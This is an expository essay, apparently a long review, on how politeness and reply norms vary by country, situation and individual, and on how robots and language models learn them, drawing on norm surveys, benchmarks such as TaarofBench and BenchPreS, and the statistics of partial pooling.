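The mean is 5 and the variance is 6.5. The two situations average 7 and 3, each 2 points from the mean, so the situation contributes 2² = 4 to the variance. The countries average 5.5 and 4.5, which contributes 0.5² = 0.25. Each person's average is 1.5 points from their country's average, which contributes 1.5² = 2.25. So the situation accounts for about 62% of the variance, differences between people in the same country for 35%, and the country for 4%.

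These shares depend on what the researchers chose to ask about. If they had replaced the friend with a second shop assistant, the situation's share would have shrunk to almost nothing without any change in people's manners. If they had published only each country's average, readers couldn't tell that Ada and Bruno disagree.

Sources of variation can also matter only in combination, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose people in one country rate the bare "No" at 8 in the shop and 2 at the friend's house, while people in another give the opposite ratings. A visitor would need to know both the country and the situation to reply properly, even though neither seems to matter when looking at the averages, which are 5 for each country and each situation.

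### What 90 societies agree on

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. The researchers combined 15 behaviours, such as laughing, arguing and eating, with ten situations, such as a funeral, a library and a party, to produce 150 everyday norms. Each person rated a random selection of these norms on a six-step scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate, coded from −2.5 to +2.5. On average, about 54 people in each society rated each norm.

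The order of the ratings was similar across societies, and the norms varied far more between situations than between societies. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that someone who moves abroad and wonders whether a behaviour is acceptable will probably get much the same answer as at home. Societies differ more clearly in how permissive they are overall.

This supports designing a system to follow the situation and, to a lesser extent, giving it a single default. But the ten situations range from a funeral to a job interview to a party, and such a wide range makes an effect of situation easier to find. Situation may matter less for a chatbot that mostly helps with office emails, because its uses vary less.

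The researchers explain the differences between societies by moral priorities. They gave people nine dilemmas, such as whether it is right to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin when there is no other choice. Societies scored higher if their people put care, fairness and liberty above loyalty, authority and purity. Scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Each extra point went with behaviour ratings about 0.28 higher. On this trend, Swedes would rate behaviours about 0.9 points higher than Ethiopians, on a scale 5 points wide.

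High-scoring societies were more tolerant of vulgar behaviour in particular, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues think this is because people there care less about purity and more about harm to others. People in high- and low-scoring societies largely agreed on what was wrong with each behaviour. Their answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity and 0.92 for inconsiderateness, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The societies therefore seem to differ in how much weight they give to the same faults.

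The explanation held when the researchers controlled for national wealth, and when they controlled for neighbouring countries and related languages. It is harder to separate from religion, because the moral scores correlated at −0.83 with belief in God. A critic could reasonably argue that religion alone explains why some societies are stricter.

How vulgar people found something depended mostly on the behaviour, and the situation explained only 9% of the variance. For inconsiderateness, the situation explained 60%. Laughing out loud in a library, for instance, bothers people because others are trying to read. Refusing with a bare "No" is probably closer to inconsiderate than to vulgar, so its acceptability may also depend heavily on the setting.

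### Twenty years of change

Eriksson and colleagues also compared their results with a survey from 2000 to 2003 that covered 12 of the same behaviours. The table shows some of the changes across 22 societies.

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86.4% |
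| Laughing | −0.19 | 40.9% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

These changes are small for two decades, and people mostly still find the same things inappropriate. Norms became slightly more permissive overall but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted that people would become more tolerant of vulgarity, but people became less tolerant of it. They suggest that people may now object to vulgarity because it offends others, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

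Replies to compliments in Xi'an changed far more over a similar period. Evidently, rules about what people should say can change completely while rules about what they may do stay the same.

### What the averages leave out

The survey's comparisons between societies mainly use averages, which hide disagreements like Ada and Bruno's. Eriksson and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that people in one society generally agree. That research includes a 1974 study by the psychologists Price and Bouffard, described in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023). American college students rated 15 behaviours in 15 situations, and the ratings varied mainly by behaviour and situation, and less by rater. But college students are fairly alike in age and education, so the study probably understates how much people differ.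 *Whose Norms?* (2026) even found that people disagreed most when judging their own country's norms.

Heavy reliance on students is also a problem for the 90-society survey. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) report in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* that students made up 70% of the average society's sample. Averages for students alone were almost identical to those for the full sample, but this is not very reassuring because most of the full sample were students. The samples' answers about God and personal freedom resembled those from nationally representative surveys, which is more reassuring.

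The same researchers split each society's respondents into two halves and checked how well the halves agreed. They found that about a fifth of the variance between societies' averages was due to chance in who took part, so the real differences are somewhat smaller than the published averages suggest.

Researchers have long disagreed about how much people's values depend on their country. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) summarise the dispute in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. Fischer and Schwartz hold that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues think nations shape people more strongly than demographic differences within nations do. Wightman and colleagues compared the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries, nearly all European, with those of ten AI models. A person's country explained about as much of how closely they agreed with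 the models as 15 background characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. Country and these characteristics together explained substantially more than either did alone. This is only indirect evidence about how people differ from each other, but it suggests that knowing a person's country is informative and that a system that considers only country misses a lot.

### From actions to words

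None of the 150 norms concerns the wording of a reply. Eriksson and colleagues asked whether it is appropriate to talk in a job interview, but not how an applicant should respond when the interviewer praises their CV. Two societies could agree that talking is appropriate and still disagree about how the applicant should respond. In the gratitude study, for example, speakers of all the languages usually helped when asked but differed in how often they said thanks.

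The situations are also mostly places and events. A rating for a restaurant doesn't distinguish between eating with a friend and eating with the boss, which matters a great deal when someone turns down an offer.

A little evidence suggests that wording follows a similar pattern. *Cross cultural and situational variation in requesting behaviour* compared requests by native English speakers with those of Greek learners of English. The groups largely agreed on how requests should change from one situation to another, with some cultural disagreement. But two groups can't represent the world, and learners may phrase a request differently because their English is limited rather than because Greek manners differ.

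### Five countries and 21 models

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose between replies to everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing. Each person saw 20 requests, each with four possible replies. Three were prepared to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between, and the fourth was the ordinary reply of one of Meta's Llama models.

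The main analysis used two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Each choice counted as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's score on each scale was the average of these numbers.

In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned towards each of the four combinations of values. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests, and another model placed the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both scales. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional replies in Hindi.

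People bring different religions, incomes and upbringings to the same request. Models probably resemble each other because developers train them on similar text and then push each one towards replies that do well in pooled ratings. Making models choose their words more randomly did not reliably make their advice more varied, since a model can phrase the same secular advice in many ways.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because some of the spread among people is due to chance. Each person probably saw about seven requests per scale. If people had chosen at random among the three prepared replies, about a quarter of them would still have scored below 0.3 or above 0.7. The models' scores averaged many more requests, so chance affected them less. But chance can't explain why the models' scores fall to one side while people's scores centre on the middle.

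### Why similar replies hide preferences

Zhang and colleagues give the example of grieving users, some of whom would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would like a secular one. If a developer offers only secular replies, users' choices can't show which kind they prefer.

This is easy to calculate with the personal weights described earlier. Suppose a religious user has a weight of 0.9 on faith, an atheist has −0.9, and both have 0.2 on brevity.

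| Choice | Religious user | Atheist |
|---|---|---|
| Short secular reply (faith 0, brevity 3) over long secular reply (faith 0, brevity 1) | 60% | 60% |
| Long religious reply (faith 2, brevity 1) over short secular reply (faith 0, brevity 3) | 80% | 10% |

In the first comparison, the replies are equal on faith, so the weight each user gives faith doesn't affect the choice. The two users therefore look identical, no matter how many such choices they make.

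When models wrote four replies independently, only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply and 30% included one that stressed security. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all four replies together and make them represent diverse values, which raised the shares to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

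They then tested whether the new sets made preferences easier to learn. A model acted as a user who always favoured one kind of value, and they trained chatbots on its choices. With independently written replies, even from 21 different models, the trained chatbots beat the originals about half the time, roughly chance. With the varied sets, they won about 70 to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that the options limit what a chatbot can learn, but it doesn't show that real users would like the trained chatbots better, because the same model made the choices and judged the results.

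Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The typical participant had 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 shared requests. Yet Eldagla and colleagues found almost no benefit from personal weights in this data. Perhaps people's choices depend more on the particular request than on stable tastes, or the weighting method is poor at finding those tastes. The instruction to vary values may also leave manners unchanged. For example, four replies that disagree about faith can all open with "I'm so sorry for your loss".

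### Measuring all three at once

The two studies don't show which source of variation is largest for replies. One mainly compares average ratings of behaviour and the other compares individual choices between values, so their results aren't on a common scale. But they make it hard to defend a system that chooses replies using only its user's country. Almost everywhere, the setting affects what is acceptable, and people from the same country often choose different replies to the same request. It is less certain whether a person's own record would predict their next choice much better.

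For a system that has to choose a reply, differences between countries, people or situations matter only if they change how the replies rank. If people in one country are less permissive overall and rate every reply a point lower, the highest-rated reply stays the same.

To find out, researchers could ask 200 people in each of 20 countries to rate six replies in each of five situations. Local speakers should write the replies, so that the replies include the usual forms and really differ in manners. The situations should be ones where people use AI systems, and should specify who is talking to whom. Everyone would rate all 30 combinations, and six of them again a month later. This would take 144,000 ratings, less than a fifth of the 833,930 in the 90-society survey.

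The second round matters because someone who prefers a softened refusal in March and a blunt one in April may have no stable preference to learn. In the 90-society survey, each person rated about 33 norms, which is enough to tell who is strict in general. Without repeated ratings, though, it is hard to distinguish a personal view about one norm from a careless answer.

The analysis also has to account for differences between individual raters and between the replies they rate. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) did this for ratings of offensive language, since some people are strict about everything and some remarks offend almost everyone. In the two datasets it analysed in full, no background characteristic had a dependable effect by itself, but in one of them, hateful words influenced older people's ratings more than younger people's. A comparison of average ratings by age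 could easily miss this.

If the ranking of replies hardly changed across countries, situations and people, one default would be enough. If it changed mainly by country, that would favour following the community. If it changed mainly by situation, that would favour following the role. Differences between people in the same country would favour following the individual, provided those differences lasted at least a month. The researchers should also ask people separately which reply they would expect and which they would like, because a single rating of how good a reply is would mix the norm with the preference.

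## Whether machines can learn a community's rules of reply

A system can follow a community's rules only if it has some way of learning them. Engineers were working on this with greeting robots years before most people had used a chatbot.

### A robot that learned to shake hands

Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2015), in *A Novel Greeting Selection System for a Culture-Adaptive Humanoid Robot*, gave a robot Japanese greeting habits and then tried to teach it German ones. They had in mind a foreigner who arrives with the wrong manners and learns the right ones after a few awkward meetings. The researchers left out kissing because the robot had no mouth, but it could bow, nod, raise a hand, shake hands or hug.

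Before each greeting, an operator entered some facts about the meeting: the person's gender, their rank relative to the robot, how well the two knew each other, and whether they were at work or in public. The robot then picked the gesture with the highest score under a rule called Naive Bayes:

score = how common the gesture is × how often it goes with the first fact × how often it goes with the second fact × …

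Suppose the robot meets a stranger of higher rank. The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic. The middle columns give the share of all bows, or of all handshakes, that people exchange with strangers and with superiors.

| Gesture | How common | With strangers | With superiors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bow | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| Handshake | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.024 |

The odds favor the bow by almost nine to one. The rule is called "naive" because it treats the facts as unrelated, although strangers and superiors may well overlap. It needs little data, which suited the researchers because the published studies of greetings had gaps. For example, a study of how men and women greet each other might not mention rank.

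After each greeting, the person rated it from 1 to 5, and anyone who gave it 3 or less named a better one. The program then adjusted the weights for that setting, in smaller steps as the training went on. If each low rating halved the bow's weight and doubled the handshake's, weights of 0.90 and 0.10 would become 0.45 and 0.20 after one low rating and 0.225 and 0.40 after two, and the robot would then switch to a handshake.

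Eighteen Germans had a total of 30 interactions with the robot. By the end, it bowed much less and shook hands more, and it had started to hug in some settings because participants had suggested it. The researchers compared the robot's final weights with two reference tables by adding up the squared differences. The total was 0.324 for a table from earlier studies of German greetings and 0.636 for the Japanese table the robot had started with. The final weights were therefore closer to the German table, though these two figures don't show how far the weights had moved towards it.

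### What eighteen people can teach about a country

Data from 18 people is enough to teach a robot that Germans often shake hands, but not much about finer distinctions. If half of 18 randomly chosen Germans favoured a handshake in some setting, the true share among all Germans could easily be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

The experiment had even less evidence than that for each setting. It had only 30 interactions for 36 settings (combinations of two genders, two places, three ranks and three degrees of familiarity), so at least six settings got no direct feedback. The participants were also judging a robot in a laboratory, and they may expect something different from a colleague.

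In *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) objected that a robot learning this way needs a long time or a lot of data for every new culture. They wanted robots to start with expert knowledge about a country and then adjust to the person.

*S.E.A.G.R* (Hussain, Bhura and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer greeting robot that looks up greetings in a table instead of learning them. It is designed for places such as conferences, where visitors wear badges linked to their declared nationality. The robot scans the badge and finds the matching greeting in the table, which has a bow for Japan, a namaste for India and an offered handshake for Germany. If it finds no match, it nods, says hello and keeps its distance. It also makes smaller, shorter gestures when the visitor's face looks stressed, although the designers admit that it can't distinguish distress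 from a naturally tense expression.

The robot doesn't guess anyone's culture from their looks, which is an advantage. But its table leaves out rank and familiarity, which the 2015 robot took into account, so a Japanese student and a Japanese professor get the same bow. Hussain and colleagues have not tested the design on users, and they warn that a machine performing a namaste may seem patronising. They suggest letting visitors state a preferred greeting when they register. This would probably work better than the table, and visitors could enter a greeting as easily as their nationality.

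### Chatbots and taarof

Chatbots have a big advantage over these robots because they are trained on text in which a huge number of people describe and practise their manners. Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested how much five chatbots had learned about taarof, the Persian ritual of offering, refusing and insisting. Their test, TaarofBench, has 450 short role plays involving gifts, bills, compliments and the like. About 70% of them call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place.

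Each role play gave the chatbot the setting, the two roles and the other person's words, and the chatbot wrote a reply. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then judged whether the reply matched the researchers' written description of the expected behaviour. Its judgements agreed with human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

The chatbots got 34 to 42% of the scenes right where taarof was expected. Non-Iranians in the same study got 42.3%, and native speakers got 81.8%. Where directness was fine, the chatbots got 76 to 93% right. They did best with gifts and worst with requests and compliments. Gifts may have been easier because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also includes refusing a gift at first.

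A developer who measured only general politeness would miss most of this problem, because software rated most replies from Llama 3, a small Meta model, as at least somewhat polite.

Translating the scenes into Persian raised every chatbot's score. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o gained 33.1 points. The English versions already identified the setting as Iran, and removing this detail hardly affected the larger models. So these models had apparently learned a good deal about taarof but didn't use it when prompted in English.

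Showing Llama 3 twelve worked examples raised its score from 37.2% to 57.6%. The researchers also tried training the model further, either to imitate good replies or with Direct Preference Optimization, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula directly to pairs of good and bad replies.

| Llama 3 | Right where taarof is expected | Right where it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
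| After imitating good replies | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| After comparing good and bad replies | 79.5% | 70.4% |

The best result is close to the native speakers' score. The model also improved in scenes that don't call for taarof, so it didn't simply learn to use taarof everywhere. But GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also judged the results, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-4 accepts. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that the benchmark covers one narrow kind of interaction in one culture. The training shows that a developer can teach a model one custom with a few hundred examples, but developers would have to repeat this for every other custom.

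The chatbots in this study date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's best models would do. More recent tests in South Asian languages, which include some newer models, show mixed results.

### Three ways to say "you" in Bangla

Bangla speakers must choose among three words for "you". *Apni* is for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* is for peers and others on familiar terms, and *tui* is for close friends, siblings and children. *BANGLASOCIALBENCH* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on this choice and on other forms of address, such as kinship terms and titles. It also included puzzles about kinship, for which Bangla has many more words than English, and questions about everyday customs. Native speakers wrote all 1,719 items. The table shows some of the scores.

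| Model | Forms of address | Kinship puzzles | Social customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2% | 31.9% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 67.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.2% | 68.1% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.2% | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.5% | 89.0% | 86.7% |

Google's Gemini improved by 24 points on the kinship puzzles from one version to the next, but by only 5 points on forms of address and about 1 on customs. Each puzzle has a single answer that a model can work out step by step. Choosing a pronoun also depends on judging how close two people are, and better reasoning seems to have helped less with that. This comparison covers only two models, both now old.

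Most models made far more errors by being too formal than by being too familiar. They often chose *apni* where *tumi* or *tui* was right, especially when an older person was speaking to a younger one. Sijan and colleagues suspect this is because much of the Bangla text available for training is formal. The pattern resembles treating every user as a stranger, which looked like the safest default earlier, but in Bangla it could make an aunt address her small nephew as *apni*.

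The models also seemed to favor one answer too strongly. In 157 of the 590 pronoun scenes, native speakers accepted two of the three words. The researchers could see the answer probabilities for six of the models, and in a typical scene of this kind, five of the six put practically all the probability on one word. Such a model could choose an acceptable word and still wrongly correct a user who had chosen the other acceptable word.

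### "Let's see, I'll try"

Refusals are a harder test because people often avoid saying no. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) contains 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam that depend on what a speaker means rather than on the literal words. In one, a woman answers an invitation in Hindi with "dekhte hain, try karungi", or "let's see, I'll try". Hindi speakers hear a polite refusal, but models predicted that she would come. An assistant that made this mistake while planning the event would order too much food.

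Models also misread people who say no when they mean yes. At a Malayalam wedding, a young relative accepts a gift of cash while saying it wasn't necessary. Custom requires this reply, but the models took it as a real rejection.

Some of the multiple-choice questions included one wrong answer based on a literal reading. When models got these questions wrong, they chose the literal answer 59.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

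The format of the question also made a big difference. In one task, models chose the best interpretation of a remark from four options. In another, they had to say whether a statement about a remark followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. The best model overall, Google's Gemma 4 31B, got 86% right in the first task and 43% in the second. All five models did better with the four options in every language. So a model may miss a soft refusal that it would recognise if someone offered that reading.

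The test covers only five models, none of them among the strongest available, and has only about ten questions of each kind in each language. One native speaker wrote the questions for each language, so the answers counted as correct may partly reflect that person's habits.

### Predicting a norm and acting on it

Models look much better when they only have to predict how people rate behaviour. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate the average ratings, from 0 to 9, that 555 Americans had given 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any of the 555 people. Three later models beat at least 96% of the people.

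However, the people were giving their own opinions, while the models were estimating an average. Someone who knows that most Americans dislike singing on buses may still rate it highly because they enjoy it. Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because people's ratings mostly reflect what they think the shared norm is. That is partly true, but asking people to estimate the average too would have been fairer.

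The models also tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, and two of the three later models also rated it far too low. The models' ratings were probably for reading a novel, while people's were for reading hymns and prayers.

Success in the United States doesn't extend to predicting differences between countries. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models from 2025 and early 2026 to estimate the ratings in their survey of 150 norms in 90 societies. The differences the models estimated between societies were on average less than half as large as those in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33 between their estimates and the survey. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the older GPT-5 on both measures.

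A model can be accurate within each country and still miss the differences between countries. Suppose people in one country rate laughing at a party at 2.0 and laughing at a funeral at −2.0, while people in another rate them at 1.6 and −1.8. A model that predicts 1.8 and −1.9 for both countries is never off by more than 0.2, but it has learned nothing about how the countries differ. Because societies largely agree about which behaviours suit which situations, a model can easily appear well informed this way. *CultureForest* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model correctly judged that someone shouldn't renegotiate a price after confirming it, but apparently relied on general business ethics rather than the local rule.

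The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about what they find vulgar. This suggests that models will have trouble with everyday replies, which are mostly ordinary talk.

Acting on a norm is probably harder than rating it. A rating question names the behaviour, the setting and often the country, so the model only has to give a number. To reply well, a model has to notice that a norm applies, work out what it requires and find suitable words, usually without a reminder. The taarof results fit this explanation, since the larger models did much better when the same scenes were in Persian.

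*CCBENCH* (2026) tested models on health questions that only implied the user's culture. The models were good at avoiding taboos but rarely took the actions a custom called for. A model can avoid a taboo by leaving something out, but taarof requires a guest to actively refuse an offer they might like to accept. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) states the same gap in its title.

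Models can abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a false norm, such as a claim that people open gifts immediately in a place where they don't. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined why this happens, testing models on 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. Deferring to the user isn't always a mistake, because a user who lives in the place may know better than the model, but a model that accepts any stated norm will also accept false ones.

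### Guessing culture from a name or a language

A system that had learned every community's rules would still have to work out which ones apply. The user's language and name are tempting clues because the system doesn't have to ask for them.

Language is useful, as the Persian prompts showed, but it doesn't identify a community. Eriksson and colleagues used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and none of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic. Prompting in local languages made the models' estimates vary more between societies, but in a closer test this extra variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. Someone who writes in Persian may have grown up in Toronto, and heritage speakers in the taarof study knew the rules less well than native speakers.

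English isn't a neutral choice either. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, the models' ratings were closest to the ones they gave for the United States in three cases out of four, and second closest in the other. But they weren't especially close to Americans' own survey answers. Without other information, then, a user gets roughly a model's idea of American manners.

Guessing users' community from their names can produce many errors, even when the names are good clues. Suppose 5% of an app's users belong to a community, and 60% of its members have a name typical of it, compared with 2% of other users. Such names are 30 times as common inside the community. But among 1,000 users, 30 members and 19 other people would have one, so a system that treated all 49 as members would be wrong about 39% of them. Some members would also dislike the community's usual manners.

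Models can also fail to use what a name does suggest. Sijan and colleagues gave them scenes with typically Hindu or Muslim names and asked for the right kinship term. Hindu and Muslim Bangla speakers share many of these terms but not all. Hindu families, for example, use *thakurma* for a grandmother. When models mixed up the two sets, most tended to use Muslim terms for Hindu families. Muslims are the large majority in Bangladesh, so the models may have defaulted to the most common terms there. A system that follows the majority in this way would give Hindu users another community's terms.

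Even a correct answer can rest on a stereotype. In one taarof scene, a woman offers a colleague some of her lunch. GPT-4o declined, as the ritual requires, but explained that it wouldn't be proper for them to share food, given their genders. The taarof rule in this scene is the same for men and women, and nobody had told the model it was playing a man. GPT-4o was also right more often when the other person was a woman (43.6%) than when he was a man (30.9%), so a test that counts only correct answers could reward prejudice.

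This kind of stereotyping is also hard to check for. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares six ways of signalling who a user is, including names and past conversations, and finds that the results depend on which one is used. A developer who tested only names might conclude that a model treats everyone alike, even though a test using past conversations could show that it doesn't.

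Bruno and colleagues propose letting a robot act on a first guess about someone's culture, then check and correct the guess as it gets to know the person. In a scene that nursing experts wrote for them, a robot meets Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who has lived in Britain since she was 20. The robot hugs her without asking whether she wants a hug, then asks whether she would prefer to be called "Kyria Maria", *Kyria* being Greek for "Mrs". She is pleased, but a real Mrs Christou might have wondered why the robot assumed she was a foreigner after 55 years in Britain.

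## Learning one person's preferences from little evidence

A system that starts from a guess about someone's culture, as the robot did with Mrs Christou, has to decide how quickly to abandon it. If it does so after one or two remarks, it may overfit to them, as the assistant did when it took two hurried requests on a train as evidence of a lasting preference, but if it never does, it learns nothing about the person. The standard statistical compromise is partial pooling, which estimates a person's preference by weighing their own record against their group's average.

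### Two observations or twenty

Suppose a system rates how formal a user wants its replies to be, from 0 to 10. The user's group averages 6. People's long-run averages vary around that with a variance of 2.25, so a typical person is about 1.5 points away. Single observations of the same person vary far more, with a variance of 9, because people get tired, hurry, or write to somebody different. The system has observed a new user, Tomás, n times, and it gives his own average this weight:

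weight = (n × 2.25) / (n × 2.25 + 9)

The rest of the weight goes to the group. If two observations of Tomás average 2, his record gets a weight of 4.5/13.5, or 1/3, and the estimate is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 6 = 4.67. The system should write to him a bit more casually than to most people, but not as casually as the two observations suggest. If twenty observations average 2, the weight rises to 0.83 and the estimate falls to 2.67.

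The last three columns of the table give the expected squared error, which is the squared difference between the estimate and the person's true long-run average, averaged over many people in the group.

| Observations | Weight on own record | Estimate for Tomás | Error using only own record | Error using only the group | Error with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 4.67 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
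| 4 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 2.67 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.38 |

With fewer than four observations, a system that ignored people's own records would do better than one that relied on them entirely. On average, pooling beats both. But if Tomás really is a 2, then after two observations the expected squared error is about 7.6 with pooling, compared with 4.5 using only his own record. Pooling makes predictions less accurate for people with unusual tastes and more accurate for everyone else. Anyone who thinks a machine should follow the individual could fairly object to this.

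The numbers are invented but plausible. Differences between people make up 20% of the total variance here (2.25 out of 11.25). *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that this share is typically 20 to 40% in personality research, and found about 27% in its own data. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes that this data came from Reddit and that the analysis did not remove measurement noise, so part of the remaining 73% or so is due to chance.

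People's choices between replies are noisy too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same reply 68% of the time. When they had first called one reply only slightly better, they favoured it again 59% of the time.

### Twenty work emails

The formula assumes that the observations come from a fair mix of situations. Suppose that twenty observations of another user, Rita, all come from work emails and average 8. The formula gives an estimate of 7.67. If she then asks for help with a text to a close friend, for which she would prefer about 3, the draft will be far too formal. Collecting more work emails would only move the estimate closer to 8.

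The estimate went wrong because all twenty emails came from the same situation. If the variance of 9 consists of 6 from differences between situations and 3 from passing moods and accidents, averaging twenty emails reduces the 3 to 3/20 = 0.15 but leaves the 6 unchanged. Rita's average therefore has a variance of 6.15, not 0.45, and its proper weight is 2.25/(2.25 + 6.15), or about 0.27. Two observations from two different situations would get a weight of 0.33. Twenty emails from one setting can therefore be weaker evidence of how someone likes to write in general than two messages from different settings.

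The system should also compare Rita's writing with other people's writing in the same setting. If her whole group writes at about 8 to colleagues and 3 to friends, her emails show only that she is typical, and the best estimate for the text is 3. One remedy is to store each preference with its setting. The user profiles in *LikeBench* (2025) do this, with labels such as "Formal at Work" and "Casual with Friends" alongside "Always Formal".

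### Emojis for the loan officer

Assistants that remember their users sometimes apply preferences in the wrong setting. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the stored preferences of ten invented users, such as a humorous tone, emojis, or the nickname "Rambo". The models then wrote to 39 formal recipients, including tax officials and insurers. Human annotators had marked which preferences suited each message. For example, bold type might be fine in a letter about a tax discrepancy, but jokes would not.

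The models applied between 38% and 86% of the preferences they should have left out. For example, one loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Every model could recall all the preferences when asked, so memory wasn't the problem. The researchers also told four of the models to use only the preferences that suited the task.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the instruction |
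|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

The instruction removed most of the problem in two models with little downside, though Yoon and colleagues stress that it did not solve it. The test included only clear cases, and newer models have since replaced the two tested. An instruction like this would probably help less with doubtful cases, such as whether to joke with a colleague one has met twice.

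*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) examines why models over-personalize. When asked only whether each preference applied, Gemma 4 31B rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones. When it was asked to write the message, those same preferences influenced its writing so strongly that the messages scored 9.44 out of 10 for leakage. Making it state its decision before writing cut the score to 1.83, but it also used fewer suitable preferences.

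Their explanation is that being about to write a reply biases a model towards applying whatever it has stored, but leaves its ability to tell the cases apart mostly intact. They estimated the size of this bias from separate examples and subtracted it from the model's score for "apply", which reduced leakage and kept most of the useful personalisation.

### The wrong group

Partial pooling also goes wrong if the system puts someone in the wrong group. Suppose Tomás belongs to a community that averages 3, but the system has assigned him to the one that averages 6. After two observations averaging 2, it estimates 4.67 when it should estimate 2.67. For people misplaced like this, the expected squared error is 5.5, which is worse than the 4.5 from relying on their own two observations alone.

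The error shrinks from 2 points after two observations to half a point after twenty, but a user who gets replies that suit them poorly may leave before then.

When a system isn't sure which group a person belongs to, it should start from the average of each possible group, weighted by the probability that the person belongs to it. In the earlier example of guessing from names, about 61% of the people with a typical name belonged to the community. If members average 3 and everyone else averages 6, the system should start such a user at 0.61 × 3 + 0.39 × 6, or about 4.2. Because this starting point is less certain, the system should also give the person's own record more weight than if it knew the group. With two observations, that weight rises from 1/3 to about a half.

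Cai and colleagues' shared starting weights work much like the group average in partial pooling. The researchers argue that without them, training personal weights on a few choices inevitably leads to overfitting. Because every user starts from the same weights, the method can't assign anyone to the wrong group, but it also can't use a group that a user says they belong to.

### Predicting what one person wants to read

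*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models predict individual preferences. It uses questions about arts, lifestyle and society from 2,830 users, together with the users' past questions and a list of criteria for what would satisfy each person. For every question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer average scores of at least 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the personal criteria, the answers written to meet them averaged about 4.9 and the others about 1.5.

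A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher, and random guessing would pass 50% of the time. The table shows some of the results. Labels such as "3B" give a model's size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

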